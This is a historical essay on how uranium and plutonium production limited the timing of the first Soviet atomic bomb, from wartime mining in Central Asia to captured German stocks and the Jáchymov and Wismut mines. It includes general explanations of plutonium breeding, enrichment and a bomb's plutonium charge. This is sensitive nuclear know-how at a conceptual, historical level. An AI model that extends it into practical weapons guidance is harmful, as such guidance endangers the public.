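# Uranium and Plutonium Production as the Limit on the First Soviet Atomic Bomb

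## What a plutonium bomb requires, and what the Soviet Union had in August 1945

The first Soviet atomic bomb, RDS-1, exploded on 29 August 1949 on a steel tower at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. It was a copy of the plutonium bomb that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. The Americans had built their first bombs six and a half years after the discovery of nuclear fission (Goncharov and Ryabev, 2001, *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb*), and the Soviet test followed four years later. Soviet intelligence had a detailed description of the American design by October 1945, so for nearly all of those four years the Soviet project had a design but no plutonium to put into it.

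Nuclear arsenals depend on two fissile materials, plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Producing fissile material takes up most of the time and money of a first weapons programme. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, still bases its estimates of the world's arsenals partly on how much of it each state has probably produced.

### From ore to bomb

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235 and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If at least one of these splits another nucleus, the chain reaction sustains itself. In a lump of natural uranium the reaction dies out, because uranium-238 nuclei outnumber uranium-235 nuclei by about 140 to one and absorb most of the neutrons without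 splitting.

Slowing the neutrons makes a chain reaction possible in natural uranium. A uranium-235 nucleus is roughly 250 times as likely as a uranium-238 nucleus to absorb a slow neutron, which more than makes up for the rarity of uranium-235. Reactor builders therefore set rods of natural uranium into a large stack of very pure graphite, a form of carbon. Neutrons leave one rod, lose speed in collisions with carbon atoms, and enter another rod slow enough to split uranium-235. The reaction has few neutrons to spare, and impurities in the graphite or the uranium absorb some of them, so even a small excess of impurities stops it.

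The uranium-238 still absorbs some neutrons, which is how a reactor makes plutonium. A uranium-238 nucleus that absorbs a neutron turns into short-lived neptunium and then, within days, into plutonium-239. Plutonium-239 splits as readily as uranium-235, and because it is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate the two. Natural uranium in a graphite reactor is both the fuel and the raw material for plutonium, so a country that cannot enrich uranium can still make a bomb.

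Enrichment, which needs no reactor, raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium from 0.7% to about 90% for a weapon. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the plant has to separate them using a weight difference of about 1%. In gaseous diffusion, pumps force a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers in succession, and slightly more of the lighter isotope passes through each one. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) reports that the Soviet Union built four large enrichment plants between 1949 and 1963, all of which began with this method. None of them contributed to RDS-1, which used plutonium.

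The plutonium route starts with mining uranium ore. A mill crushes the ore and dissolves out the uranium to produce a concentrate. A metal works purifies the concentrate, reduces it to metal and seals short rods of the metal in aluminium to keep the cooling water off. Operators load the rods into the reactor and remove them some months later. The irradiated uranium is highly radioactive because it contains the fragments of split nuclei, and it spends several weeks under water while the shortest-lived of these decay. A separation plant then dissolves it behind thick shielding and extracts the plutonium. Another plant turns the plutonium into metal parts, which the bomb designers fit into their assembly of explosives. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* (2010) describes much the same sequence at Hanford, the American plutonium site in Washington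 state. The Soviet equivalent was Chelyabinsk-40 in the Urals, with Reactor A for irradiation, Plant B for separation and Plant V for the metal.

### The arithmetic of one bomb

Russia has never published a full account of its military plutonium production. The best public figures are those of Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, who reconstructed them from memoirs and released documents. Reactor A had a design power of 100 megawatts of heat. At that power it made about 0.1 kg of plutonium a day on average, and each tonne of irradiated uranium contained about 0.1 kg, one part in ten thousand. As for the bomb, Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, wrote the weight of its plutonium charge into his draft of the order for the test: 6,403 grams. From these figures it follows that

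- 6.4 kg ÷ 0.1 kg a day = 64 days at full power;
- 6.4 kg ÷ 0.1 kg a tonne = 64 tonnes of irradiated uranium.

Neither result allows for losses. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, about 6% of all the plutonium at Hanford went into waste, and a Soviet plant in its first months would probably not have done better.

The two results, 64 days and 64 tonnes, are also not quite consistent. Reactor A irradiated its whole load of 120 to 130 tonnes of uranium at once. After 64 days, the 6.4 kg of plutonium would be spread through the load at about 0.05 kg a tonne, and the separation plant would have to dissolve every rod to recover it. To get 6.4 kg from 64 tonnes, the operators would have to wait about 125 days, until the load averaged 0.1 kg a tonne, though rods near the centre, where neutrons are densest, would reach that level sooner. By Diakov's account, the first irradiation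 lasted about 100 days. At the nominal rate, that gives 10 kg in the load, or 0.08 kg a tonne, so one bomb would need the plutonium from about 80 tonnes.

Longer irradiation would have meant less uranium to dissolve for each kilogram of plutonium, but it would also have made the plutonium less suitable for a bomb. Plutonium-239 absorbs neutrons, and some of it becomes plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously and can set a bomb off too early. SIPRI defines weapon-grade plutonium as typically containing more than 90% plutonium-239. The Soviet project found only later that it could tolerate more plutonium-240 than it had assumed.

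Before 1948, the important quantity was the amount of uranium needed to load Reactor A. To run at 100 megawatts, the reactor needed 120 to 130 tonnes of natural uranium, about twice what one bomb required on the simple calculation, and a graphite stack of about 1,050 tonnes. *Industrial uranium-graphite reactors for plutonium production* reports that Kurchatov first started a chain reaction in this reactor with about 75 tonnes of uranium. Sustained operation took the full load because water in the channels absorbed neutrons. The project had to collect all of this uranium before it could run the reactor as designed, since half the load would not have produced half the output.

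Once loaded, a reactor of this type makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. The only way to make plutonium faster is to run the reactor at higher power, but the cooling system and the durability of the rods limit how high the power can go.

Reactor A first sustained a chain reaction on 10 June 1948 and reached 100 megawatts twelve days later. Sixty-four days at that power would have ended on 25 August 1948, almost exactly a year before the test. The test took place 445 days after the reactor started. The 100 days of irradiation and 30 to 40 days of cooling that Diakov reports account for less than a third of that time. The following sections explain the rest of the delay, and why the reactor lacked the uranium to start until nearly three years after Hiroshima.

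### The project from 1942 to August 1945

On 28 September 1942 the State Defence Committee, Stalin's war cabinet, ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research on fission and to report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Two months later the committee instructed the ministry for non-ferrous metals to start mining uranium, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001), an economic history based on Russian publications of the 1990s. In February 1943 the committee put the nuclear physicist Kurchatov in scientific charge, and in April the Academy founded Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow for him to run. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, supervised the work for the government.

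Kurchatov's laboratory was tiny. According to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), its initial resources included a gram of radium, 20 kg of uranium, 6 tonnes of steel, two lathes, 30,000 roubles and ten apartments. The paper comes from the institute that grew out of the laboratory and is celebratory in tone, but its inventory is taken from the archives. It gives a staff of 100 in 1944, including support workers. Shamberg gives 74 at the end of that April, 25 of them scientists.

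Kurchatov had settled on plutonium early. In March 1943, in a handwritten note to one of the officials overseeing the work, he suggested that a "uranium boiler", his term for a reactor, could produce a new element suitable for a bomb. In July 1943 he told Molotov that the country needed to accumulate 100 tonnes of uranium in 1944 and 1945, five thousand times what he had started with and not far below what Reactor A eventually held. By the spring of 1944 he was reporting that the theoretical research was complete and that practical work now depended on uranium. A government resolution of April 1944 called for 500 kg of uranium metal that year. The first ingot, weighing a little over a kilogram, came in December.

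That September Kurchatov had appealed to Lavrentiy Beria, the chief of the secret police and Molotov's deputy on the project. "The situation is particularly unfavorable with raw materials and separation issues," he wrote, in the translation that Kovalchuk and colleagues print. "Separation" most probably refers to separating the isotopes of uranium, or enrichment. He also complained that the organisations involved had no common leadership. On 3 December 1944 the State Defence Committee gave Beria oversight of the uranium work.

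Kurchatov's choice of reactor determined how much uranium the project would need. Heavy water, which contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen, slows neutrons while absorbing even fewer of them than graphite does. The first Soviet heavy-water production reactor, which started in 1951, made the same 0.1 kg of plutonium a day as Reactor A from 15 tonnes of uranium, by Diakov's figures. But it also needed more than 37 tonnes of heavy water, and in 1943 Kurchatov had hoped to have only 2 or 3 tonnes by 1946. Soviet studies in 1945 concluded that graphite reactors could produce plutonium on an industrial scale a year sooner. Kurchatov insisted on graphite over the objections of his colleague Abram Alikhanov, accepting a much larger demand for uranium to get plutonium earlier. He probably had no practical alternative, given how little heavy water there was.

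By August 1945 the laboratory had a research programme that would later need little correction, and a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) that had been making traces of plutonium since the previous September. Soviet chemists first extracted plutonium from irradiated uranium that year, according to the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy. Mining in Central Asia had barely begun. A Soviet search team had just found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany, but these had not yet reached the Soviet Union. Almost none of the industrial plant needed to turn mined uranium into a bomb existed.

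### After Hiroshima

Stalin knew of the American project before Hiroshima, and his intelligence service had told him of the July test in New Mexico. The use of the bomb in war led him to put the Soviet one ahead of everything else. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he signed a decree creating the Special Committee, chaired by Beria. Its nine members included Georgy Malenkov, who ran the Communist Party apparatus, and Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran state planning. Only two were physicists, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, and Kapitsa left in December after complaining to Stalin about how Beria treated scientists.

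The decree's list of tasks begins with research, followed by prospecting for uranium at home and in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries, creating an industry to process it, and producing special equipment. Nuclear plants and the bomb itself come last. To manage the project day to day, the decree set up the First Chief Directorate, in effect a new ministry, under Boris Vannikov, who had run munitions production during the war. No other department could interfere in its affairs or ask about them. It took over mines, factories and institutes from other ministries, and through Beria it could use prison-camp labour. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer of RDS-1, wrote decades later with Yuri Smirnov, a younger weapons physicist, that Kurchatov's programme had been correct from the start but had run on "insignificant" resources until 1945. If they are right, Hiroshima mainly changed how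 much of the economy's resources the project could claim. Shamberg, who quotes them, interprets the episode the same way.

### Pacing constraints

A pacing constraint is the step that determines when the whole project finishes, so speeding up the other steps does not bring that date forward. For example, if the designers at KB-11, the bomb design bureau at Sarov, finished their work in spring but the plutonium arrived in summer, the test would take place in summer even if they had finished earlier.

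Along the production chain the definition needs more care, because the stages follow one another. A plant can begin work only when its builders have finished it and the stage before has delivered something to process. Its starting date is the later of the two:

start of a stage = the later of (plant ready, feed delivered).

The date of the test can be worked out by following the chain from the mine to the bomb. Each stage can begin only when its plant is built and its feed has arrived. If the plant is ready after the feed, construction is delaying the project, but if the feed arrives after the plant is ready, the cause is at an earlier stage. Processing time, such as the months of irradiation, must be added in either case. The constraint can also change over time, so ore may limit progress in 1945 and a chemical plant may limit it in 1948.

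Two kinds of physical evidence help to identify the limiting step: material piling up for a plant that is behind schedule, and a finished plant standing idle while it waits for feed. Complaints are weaker evidence, since every Soviet manager had reason to complain about supplies. Kurchatov's complaints of 1943 and 1944 deserve more weight than most because the quantities support them.

The dates alone may not show whether the reactor or the separation plant was the constraint in late 1948. The reactor reached full power on 22 June. After 100 days of irradiation and 30 to 40 days of cooling, its first uranium would have been ready for separation by early November. Plant B, the separation plant, opened on 22 December. The uranium may have waited six or seven weeks for the plant, which would make the plant the constraint at that point. Or stoppages at the reactor may have spread the 100 days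 of irradiation over a longer period, so that the plant and the uranium were ready at about the same time. Deciding between these explanations requires the operating history of the reactor and the plant.

### Outline, 1942 to 1949

Kovalchuk and colleagues give the dates for the government orders and for Plants B and V. Shamberg gives the dates for the mining order and the German uranium, and Diakov gives those for Reactor A and the first plutonium metal.

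| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 September 1942 | State Defence Committee orders fission research to resume |
| 27 November 1942 | The committee orders uranium mining to begin |
| 11 February 1943 | Kurchatov becomes scientific head; Laboratory No. 2 follows on 12 April |
| 3 December 1944 | Beria takes over supervision |
| Mid-1945 | Soviet team finds about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany |
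| 20 August 1945 | Stalin creates the Special Committee and the First Chief Directorate |
| October 1945 | Soviet intelligence has a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb |
| December 1945 | Government approves the site in the Urals for Reactor A and Plants B and V |
| April 1946 | Government sets up KB-11 to design the bomb |
| 25 December 1946 | F-1, an experimental reactor in Moscow, sustains a chain reaction |
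| 10 June 1948 | Reactor A starts; it reaches 100 megawatts on 22 June |
| 22 December 1948 | Plant B opens |
| February 1949 | Plant V opens |
| 16 April 1949 | First plutonium metal |
| 29 August 1949 | Test of RDS-1 |

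## The first uranium: Soviet mines and captured German stocks, 1942 to 1946

The Soviet Union had plenty of uranium in the ground. *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days* (Ichikawa, 2021), a historian's review of the published Russian documents, puts the country's output in 1970 at 17,500 tonnes, enough to load Reactor A about 140 times. But in 1942 the country had hardly any uranium in stock, and its geologists knew of only a few small deposits, most of them in one part of Central Asia.

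### Prospecting for radium

Before the discovery of fission, uranium had few uses beyond colouring glass and ceramic glazes. Miners dug its ore for radium, which forms as uranium decays and which doctors used to treat cancer and skin disease. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces Russian production to a prospector named Spechev, who took a sample in 1899 while looking for copper at Tiuia-Muiun, on the edge of the Fergana Valley in what is now Kyrgyzstan. Chemists in St Petersburg found uranium in the sample, and in 1908 a private company started mining there for radium. The Bolsheviks ended private prospecting after 1917. State-funded scientists led by the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky took over the search, and they also had to persuade the government that the ore was worth finding.

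Between 1923 and 1936 Tiuia-Muiun produced 5,000 tonnes of ore and 17 to 20 grams of radium. Ore contains about three million times as much uranium as radium, so this ore must have held at least 50 to 60 tonnes of uranium, nearly half a load for Reactor A. Uranium was a waste product at the time and there was little reason to stockpile it, and at the end of 1940 Soviet scientists had 1.5 tonnes.

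Demand for radium led to few new uranium mines. Tiuia-Muiun closed in 1936 after the miners hit groundwater, and by then most Soviet radium came from salt water in the Ukhta oilfield in northern Russia, where oil production had already covered the cost of drilling. Geologists had located a second deposit in 1927, at Taboshar in northern Tajikistan, by tracing a radioactive stone in a museum collection to its origin. Taboshar remained the richest known source of Soviet uranium for decades, but its ore was poor. The state shut the mine in 1929, had reopened it by 1934, and lowered its official status in 1941, which Vernadsky called "unintentional sabotage".

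The discovery of fission strengthened Vernadsky's case for uranium, and in 1940 the Academy of Sciences set up a uranium commission under the radiochemist Vitaly Khlopin. The commission had little money and planned to prospect around the Fergana Valley, where geologists already knew of thin, scattered uranium ores. Mellor considers this a cautious choice by scientists in a weak position, only a few years after Stalin's purges. Ichikawa credits the campaign with some finds in Ukraine and the North Caucasus. The German invasion in June 1941 stopped the work. Soviet geologists found the large deposits of Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan only in the 1950s, once they could search from aircraft with gamma-ray detectors.

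### Taboshar and Combine No. 6

The order of November 1942 to start mining applied first to Taboshar, but the targets soon exceeded what the mine could deliver. *Уран для мира* (2014), a history of the Wismut company by Висмутяне, an association of its Soviet veterans, reprints several of the wartime documents. In August 1943 the State Defence Committee told the ministry for non-ferrous metals and the state geologists to plan for at least 100 tonnes of uranium in 1944. Kurchatov had just asked for the same amount over two years. By December the forecast for 1944 had fallen to 10 tonnes of uranium salts. Kurchatov wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, one of the officials overseeing the project, that raw material was still the bottleneck and that the start of the graphite reactor was delayed indefinitely.

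By May 1945 Laboratory No. 2 had 7 tonnes of uranium oxide, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000), a study by a physicist at one of Russia's two weapons laboratories. Uranium oxide is about 85% uranium by weight, so this was about 6 tonnes of uranium, or about 5% of what Reactor A would need. A little of the wartime supply came from the United States. In 1943 the Soviet Union bought 10 kg of uranium metal and 300 kg of compounds through Lend-Lease, the American military aid programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, allowed the sale because a refusal might have revealed that uranium was important. He also hoped to follow the shipment to the Soviet laboratory.

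The main difficulty in Central Asia was the grade of the ore, the share of uranium in the rock. Висмутяне give a range of 0.01% to 0.12% for Soviet ores. The Central Asian average in December 1946 was 0.07%, by Ichikawa's figures, and the mills recovered on average only 56% of the uranium that went into them. Combine No. 6, the enterprise that ran the Central Asian mines, dug 18,000 tonnes of ore in 1946. From these numbers it should have obtained

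18,000 tonnes × 0.07% × 56% = 7.1 tonnes of uranium,

and the 7 tonnes that it reported agree closely. Each tonne of rock therefore gave about 0.4 kg. At that yield, the 120 to 130 tonnes of uranium in Reactor A would have taken more than 300,000 tonnes of ore, or 17 to 18 years of digging at the 1946 rate. Ore from the Belgian Congo, which the United States and Britain controlled, contained up to 2.5% uranium.

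The deposits were also hard to reach. Most lay in thinly populated mountains, and at first the miners worked almost without machinery. They shovelled ore into small wagons and then loaded it onto donkeys and camels. Many of the miners were prisoners hoping for an amnesty.

On 8 December 1944, five days after giving Beria oversight of the uranium work, the State Defence Committee transferred the mines from the ministry for non-ferrous metals to his secret police, the NKVD. Beria had argued that the people in charge of the search were failing. The NKVD already had a directorate that mined and smelted metals on a large scale with camp labour. Avraamy Zavenyagin, who had built up the Arctic nickel works at Norilsk with prisoners, took charge of uranium there. In January 1945 Beria added a 40-person special office for uranium and a research institute, NII-9, to work on extracting the metal. Combine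 No. 6, later the Leninabad Mining and Chemical Combine, followed in May 1945. Ichikawa dates its founding to May 1946, but this is probably a mistake, since the same review has the combine changing ministries in October 1945.

Under the NKVD, the number of people working at the uranium mines and on their construction rose from 300 to 10,000 during 1945. The builders of three new mines that autumn were mostly convicts and "special settlers", people the state had deported from their homes. The combine had seven mines and five mills, and by 1951 it had grown to eleven mines and eight chemical plants. In the first quarter of 1946 it received 12 million roubles, more than any other production site in the atomic project, including Chelyabinsk-40. By April 1947 it employed nearly a quarter of the First Chief Directorate's staff.

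More miners could extract more ore but could not raise its uranium content. In 1946 the combine produced 7 tonnes of uranium with about 10,000 employees, or roughly 0.7 kg per person. This figure somewhat understates output per miner, because many employees were building mines rather than working in them. Even so, output was too low for the NKVD's usual method of adding prisoners to make up the shortfall in a year or two.

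Prospecting improved the outlook from 1945. The State Defence Committee had ordered a large search in 1943 and 1944, but according to Mellor it found no new deposits. In 1945 ninety parties went out and found uranium in limestone at two more Central Asian sites. Mellor gives 430 tonnes of "available ore" for the spring of that year. The figure probably refers to uranium in known deposits, because 430 tonnes of ore at Central Asian grades would have held about 0.3 tonnes of uranium, far less than Kurchatov's laboratory already had. If so, estimated reserves had tripled to about 1,400 tonnes by January 1947, though nearly all of the increase was still underground.

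### Output in 1945 and 1946

The usual figures for Soviet domestic production are 14.6 tonnes of uranium in 1945 and 50 tonnes in 1946. They appear in an annual series for 1945 to 1950 in the *Chronik der Wismut*, a history that the Wismut company's German successor issued in 1999. The series adds up to 1,071.9 tonnes. *Висмутяне* gives a domestic total of 1,072 tonnes and cites the official history of the first Soviet bomb, which Russia's atomic energy ministry published in 1995. The annual figures almost certainly come from that official history too.

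None of the other accounts gives good reason to doubt the figure for 1945. Production before that year was so small that *Analysis of the Size and Quality of Uranium Inventories in Russia* dates the start of Soviet uranium production to 1945, at Taboshar. Ichikawa repeats a figure of 471 tonnes for 1945, but this is far too high to be the uranium the mines produced and far too low to be the ore they would have had to dig. It may be another estimate of reserves.

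The figure of 50 tonnes for 1946 is less certain. Ichikawa reports from the project's documents that the Soviet Union obtained 100.8 tonnes of uranium that year, 62 of them from abroad, which leaves 38.8 tonnes from domestic mines. According to the same review, the mills extracted 20.4 tonnes, with 7 at Combine No. 6 and 13.4 at new mines in Ukraine and the North Caucasus.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from counting uranium at different stages of production. If the mills recovered 56% of the uranium, 20.4 tonnes of product correspond to about 36 tonnes in the ore, close to the figure of 38.8 tonnes. The figure of 50 tonnes is still higher and is best treated as an upper estimate. The amount ready for use was certainly smaller. By the end of 1946, domestic uranium covered less than half of what F-1, the experimental reactor in Moscow, required.

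### The search of Germany and Austria

On 23 March 1945, at a meeting in Stalin's office, Beria proposed sending teams into Germany to look for atomic technology and the people who had developed it. The next day he put Zavenyagin in charge. SMERSH, the military counter-intelligence service, handled the operations, and two physicists from Laboratory No. 2, Lev Artsimovich and Yulii Khariton, gave scientific advice.

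Uranium soon became a target as well. On 11 April the head of state security passed Beria a report from his London station chief, whose source said that the Germans had moved the uranium stocks of Belgium and France to Silesia and other eastern parts of Germany in 1942. The Soviet leadership learned from this report that there was uranium in the territory its armies were about to occupy, though not exactly where.

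Soviet forces captured Vienna first. Viktor Shevchenko, the director of NII-9, and Igor Golovin of Laboratory No. 2 arrived on 13 April and spent four weeks questioning scientists at the city's institutes. They brought back nearly 340 kg of uranium metal, at a time when Soviet chemists were producing it only by the kilogram. They also brought back a list of companies that might have made uranium for the German project, including the Auer company, which turned out to be the main producer.

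Zavenyagin's group reached Berlin on the evening of 3 May. Nearly all the physicists wore NKVD colonels' uniforms for secrecy. Close to 40 Soviet atomic scientists went to Germany in those weeks, when Laboratory No. 2 had fewer than 100 staff. Oleynikov infers from this that research in Moscow nearly stopped for two months. The group shipped laboratories back to the Soviet Union and recruited or detained German specialists, including Nikolaus Riehl, Auer's chief scientist, who later worked on uranium metal at Elektrostal.

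At Auer's plant in Oranienburg, north of Berlin, a Soviet team found nearly 100 tonnes of fairly pure uranium oxide, along with specifications and descriptions of the process. On 15 March, at Groves's request, 612 American bombers had attacked the plant to keep it out of Soviet hands. They wrecked the buildings, but most of the oxide evidently survived.

Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, a specialist in isotope separation, did not know about Oranienburg when they began their own search. They reasoned that some Congolese uranium had probably ended up in Germany, because the Germans had occupied Belgium, which owned the Congo's rich uranium mines. Zavenyagin gave them a car and a driver.

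At a factory in the Berlin district of Grünau, which had made paint before the war and gas masks during it, a bookkeeper directed the physicists to a small building where someone had experimented with uranium. The factory's records showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tonnes of uranium, but not where it had gone. In Potsdam the physicists learned the name of the head of the company's Belgian office, and SMERSH arrested him. He admitted to the physicists that the uranium existed but would not tell them where it was, so Kikoin returned him to SMERSH. By morning, its interrogators had learned that the uranium was in Neustadt.

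Germany had about twenty towns named Neustadt, ten of them in the Soviet zone. Khariton and Kikoin visited nine without success before finding more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in the tenth, Neustadt-Glewe in Mecklenburg. The oxide was in the warehouse of a tannery that was already working for the Soviet occupiers. The chief engineer told them that another firm had stored goods there, next to the barrels of lead used for treating hides. The physicists telephoned Zavenyagin to ask for trucks, and the local commandant ordered the townspeople to help load the oxide, which took a day.

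The uranium had almost certainly come from the Congo by way of Belgium, but accounts differ on how it reached the tannery. Висмутяне describes it as the remainder of a much larger stock at Stassfurt, in central Germany. A Soviet officer had reported in April that the Germans had brought about 1,200 tonnes of sodium uranate, a uranium compound, from Belgium to Stassfurt and later returned 150 to 200 tonnes. American troops reached the town before the Red Army, and a technical team removed nearly all of the rest within a week. In this account, some of the cargo got stuck on the boundary between the British and Soviet zones. This does not fit well with the interrogation, because the Rohes manager is unlikely to have known where the barrels were if they had gone astray during the American removal. It seems more likely that the Germans had stored part of the stock separately before the Americans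 came.

### Oxide or uranium

Accounts of the search put its total haul at anywhere from 100 to 300 tonnes, mostly because some figures are for the oxide and others are for the uranium in it. The table converts oxide to uranium at 85%. If the barrels in Neustadt-Glewe held sodium uranate instead, their conversion factor would be about 75%.

| Find or report | Weight and material | Uranium content |
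|---|---|---|
| Vienna, April–May 1945 | Nearly 340 kg of metal | 0.3 tonnes |
| Oranienburg, May 1945 | Nearly 100 tonnes of oxide | About 85 tonnes |
| Neustadt-Glewe, mid-1945 | More than 100 tonnes of oxide | About 85 tonnes or more |
| Stocks from Czechoslovakia, October 1945 | 37 tonnes of uranium products | 24.7 tonnes |
| Kurchatov's account, 1946 | 300 tonnes of oxide and other compounds | Not given |
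| Report to Stalin, January 1946 | Compounds from Germany and Czechoslovakia | 220 tonnes |

The figure of about 100 tonnes given by Shamberg and others is the weight of the oxide from Neustadt-Glewe alone. Kurchatov's 300 tonnes is the gross weight of everything found in the search of Germany. Oleynikov writes that the 300 tonnes agrees with estimates for Oranienburg and Neustadt-Glewe, but the round numbers in his article for the two sites add up to only a little over 200 tonnes. The rest may have been smaller lots of less concentrated material.

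The report that Kurchatov, Kikoin and three officials prepared for Stalin is the most useful because it gives the weight of the uranium itself. Subtracting the Czechoslovak stocks from its total leaves about 195 tonnes from Germany. If this is the uranium in Kurchatov's 300 tonnes of compounds, the compounds averaged 65% uranium, which is plausible for a mixture. German workers clearing a disused salt mine in August 1949 found another 3.5 tonnes of yellow powder containing up to 65% uranium. The individual finds in the table, including the Czechoslovak material, add up to about 195 tonnes, 25 tonnes less than the total in the report. Finds recorded only as "more than" 100 tonnes could easily account for the difference.

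The uranium went to the metalworks at Elektrostal, near Moscow, and from there into the first reactors. Kurchatov wrote in 1946 that it had substantially changed the situation for the graphite reactor and for all the project's other uranium installations.

### Did the German uranium save a year?

Khariton recalled Kurchatov's opinion that the uranium from Germany had saved the project a year. *Висмутяне* gives a more specific version as Kurchatov's own words, that "these 100 tonnes" had helped to start the first plutonium reactor a year sooner. The story of the search became public only in the 1990s. Neither version includes a calculation, but the quantities are known well enough to attempt one.

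F-1 held 46 tonnes of uranium, according to Oleynikov. Reactor A needed 120 to 130 tonnes according to Diakov, or 150 according to Oleynikov, so the two reactors together needed between 166 and 196 tonnes. This roughly agrees with Ichikawa, who puts the whole project's demand for uranium metal in 1946 and 1947 at 200 tonnes, including 150 for these two reactors.

The supply at the end of 1945 consisted of 195 tonnes from Germany, 25 from the Czechoslovak stocks and 15 from that year's domestic production. Another 101 tonnes came in during 1946 from Soviet mines and from those in Eastern Europe. Removing the German uranium from these totals gives the following, in tonnes:

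| | End of 1945 | End of 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual supply | 235 | 336 |
| Without Neustadt-Glewe | 150 | 251 |
| Without any German uranium | 40 | 141 |

Without German uranium, the project would have been 25 to 55 tonnes short of the two loads at the end of 1946. Soviet mines produced 129 tonnes in 1947, so they would have filled the gap by the middle of that year. With the German uranium, the project had enough by the autumn of 1945, about a year and a half earlier.

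The effect on the reactors was probably smaller, because a shortage of oxide delays a reactor only if everything else is ready. Reactor A did not start until June 1948, at least a year after the mines would have supplied enough uranium without German help. But making the metal was slow. About eighteen months passed between the arrival of the German oxide and the start of F-1, and without that oxide the metalworks would have been short of material to practise on for much of that time. A delay of around a year is a reasonable estimate, but one several months shorter or longer would fit the figures equally well.

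The claim is harder to defend for the 100 tonnes from Neustadt-Glewe alone. Without them, the project would still have had 150 tonnes at the end of 1945, three times the load of F-1, and would have had enough for both reactors at some point in 1946. Kurchatov may have meant all the captured German uranium, and Khariton may have remembered only the part he had found himself.

Oleynikov concludes that German resources, including equipment and expertise as well as uranium, saved the Soviet project up to five years. Uranium could not have accounted for much of that saving, because Soviet mines had produced 194 tonnes by the end of 1947, according to official figures. That was about enough for both reactors without any foreign uranium.

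The totals in the table do not subtract purification losses, and the planned enrichment plant also needed uranium. Still, at the end of 1945, two and a half years before Reactor A started, the project had more uranium than its first two reactors required. Most of it was impure powder, and no Soviet factory could yet turn it into reactor-grade metal by the tonne.

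## Uranium from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and their neighbours

The captured oxide was enough to fill the first two reactors, but not to keep them running. At full power, Reactor A used about a tonne of uranium a day, or 365 tonnes a year, to make 0.1 kg of plutonium a day. Soviet mines produced at most 50 tonnes of uranium in 1946. The nearest ore reputed to be rich was in the Ore Mountains (Erzgebirge), between Saxony and Bohemia, and the Red Army had troops on both sides of them in the late summer of 1945.

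### The Jáchymov agreement

Jáchymov, on the Bohemian side, was the most famous uranium mine in the world. Marie and Pierre Curie had discovered radium in its pitchblende, a uranium ore. Before the war the mine produced 15 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide a year, containing about 13 to 17 tonnes of uranium. According to Zeman's *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, the Red Army occupied the mine in August 1945. Nobody yet knew that the Saxon side of the mountains had much more uranium.

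Czechoslovakia was an ally with its own government, so the Soviet Union had to negotiate. On 6 October the Soviet trade attaché in Prague, Bakulin, asked the prime minister, Zdeněk Fierlinger, whether Soviet specialists could lead the planning and mining, and whether the Soviet Union could be guaranteed all the ore. President Edvard Beneš objected only to handing over the entire output. Fierlinger, who was anxious to please Stalin, suggested to Beneš that Moscow might help to move the German border in Czechoslovakia's favour, but the border did not change.

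The two governments signed a secret agreement on 23 November 1945. It made the Soviet Union the sole buyer of Czechoslovak uranium, at a price covering production costs plus a normal profit. Bakulin had proposed a jointly owned company, but the Czechoslovak ministers refused because they were nationalising industry and did not want a foreign shareholder. The mine remained a Czechoslovak state enterprise, but the Soviet side got two of the four seats on a permanent joint commission, the post of technical director and several posts for experts. Zeman thinks the model may have been the September 1944 agreement, known to Soviet intelligence, under which the United States and Britain bought Belgium's uranium from the Congo.

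Jančík (2007), in *Export of the Czechoslovak Uranium Ore to the Soviet Union in 1946-1959*, says the commission was meant to safeguard Soviet influence and reports that both countries helped pay to run the mines. In practice the Soviet side decided how much to mine and what to pay. Loewe-Hannatzsch (2020), in *Umweltpolitik im Uranerzbergbau der SAG/SDAG Wismut in der DDR*, instead dates the agreement to the end of March 1945 and names the Czechoslovak government in exile as the signatory. This is probably a mistake, because the cabinet would not have needed to discuss the Soviet draft in October and November if Beneš had already signed an agreement in the spring.

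In January 1946 the Czechoslovak foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, told the United Nations that he hoped his country's uranium would never be used for mass destruction. Fierlinger cabled him the next day to demand an explanation, because the country's obligations to the Soviet Union had to stay secret. Masaryk knew of the agreement but had not thought through what it implied.

The mine's main difficulty was labour. Czechoslovakia was expelling its German population, which included most of the people around Jáchymov. The Soviet Union began sending German prisoners of war soon after the signing, and in 1948 they made up 3,563 of the 7,966 employees. The Czechoslovak government also granted citizenship to some local Germans who agreed to work in the industry. After the Communists took power in 1948, political prisoners joined the workforce and were housed in forced labour camps beside the shafts.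 *Historie krušnohorského uranu v nesouměrné české a německé optice*, a review of the standard history, notes that the Czech literature on the region focuses mainly on these prisoners. Most of them arrived too late to affect the uranium supply for the first bomb.

### Wismut

On 14 September 1945 a Soviet-led unit began looking for uranium around Schneeberg and Johanngeorgenstadt in Saxony, according to a chronology by Wismut, now a German state company that cleans up the old mines. People had mined silver in the area since the Middle Ages, so the geologists could start from existing shafts and waste heaps. Another clue was a lung disease that had afflicted Schneeberg miners for centuries. Doctors identified it as cancer in 1879 and later linked it to radon, a radioactive gas that uranium ore gives off.

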